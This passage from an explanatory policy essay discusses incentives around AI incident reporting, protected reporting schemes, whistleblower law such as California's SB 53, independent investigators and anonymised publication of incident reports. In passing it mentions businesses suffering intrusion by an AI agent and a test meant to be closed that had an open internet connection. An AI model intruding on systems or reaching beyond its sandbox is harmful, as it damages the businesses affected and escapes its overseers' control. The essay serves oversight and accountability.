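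An AI company might welcome news of a rival's failure, but a serious incident at one company can bring regulation for all of them, as Anthropic implied when it warned about other companies' models. Victims may also prefer silence, because a business that discloses an intrusion by an AI agent reveals that its own security was weak.

The people who keep the databases also have incentives and interests of their own. A large, growing archive is easier to present to donors and policymakers as important, which may encourage editors to include borderline cases. Richards and colleagues found that the AIID's most frequent submitters were current or former editors. A few people's interests and languages can therefore influence which events enter the archive, as they did when editors searched news from the Balkans in early 2026. This doesn't imply bad faith. The archive would be much smaller without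 these editors, and they publish their rules, so others can look for what they missed.

### Protected reporting

NASA's aviation reporting scheme eases the fear of punishment partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. Wei and Heim warn that a voluntary scheme would not work if people had to report directly to an agency that might fine them.

The US federal arrangement for AI has this weakness because Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which demands reports from companies, and also chairs the FTC, which is investigating them. In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a recommendation does not itself give a company immunity.

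Such protection should not remove liability for the harm itself. If a model injures someone, prompt reporting could reduce the company's fine, but the victim should still be able to claim compensation. The penalty for concealing an incident should be heavier than the penalty for the incident itself, so that companies have reason to report doubtful cases. Even then, protection from regulators would not prevent the other consequences that Anthropic described to investors, such as damage to its reputation. Aviation's scheme also works partly because thousands of pilots use it, whereas with only a few frontier AI developers, readers could often guess which company a report came from.

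### Whistleblowers and independent investigators

Protecting whistleblowers directly addresses the lack of outside checks, because employees can report an event that their managers have classified as minor. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law probably would not protect an employee who told METR about a less serious event.

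A second difficulty, illustrated by the OpenAI dispute, is that a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. A court might eventually decide which reason was real, but by then colleagues will have drawn their own conclusions. It would help if the company and the evaluator agreed in writing, before a review began, what staff could share and who would settle doubtful cases. Employees could then speak without guessing the limits, and the company could still protect its secrets.

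Independent investigators would reduce the need for anyone to take such risks. Richards and colleagues illustrate what a proper investigation can add with the first case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Public bodies published detailed reports on the death, and a researcher used them to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. An AI investigator would need the power to obtain logs and interview staff without the company's consent. Governments could not afford to investigate tens of thousands of events this way, but they could investigate the most serious ones and a random sample of the rest.

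### Publishing anonymised reports

The EU and California keep most companies' incident reports confidential. If authorities published them without names, other developers could learn from a failure while the company that reported it avoided some of the embarrassment. The reports would have to describe the cause in enough detail to be useful, for example that a supposedly closed test had an open internet connection.

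However, an anonymous report would not put the same pressure on a company as one that names it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two cases in which publicity that identified the companies seems to have made them safer or fairer. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies reduced differences in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an audit made the differences public. Authorities could publish the causes of all reported incidents without names, but name companies that concealed an incident or let the same failure happen again.
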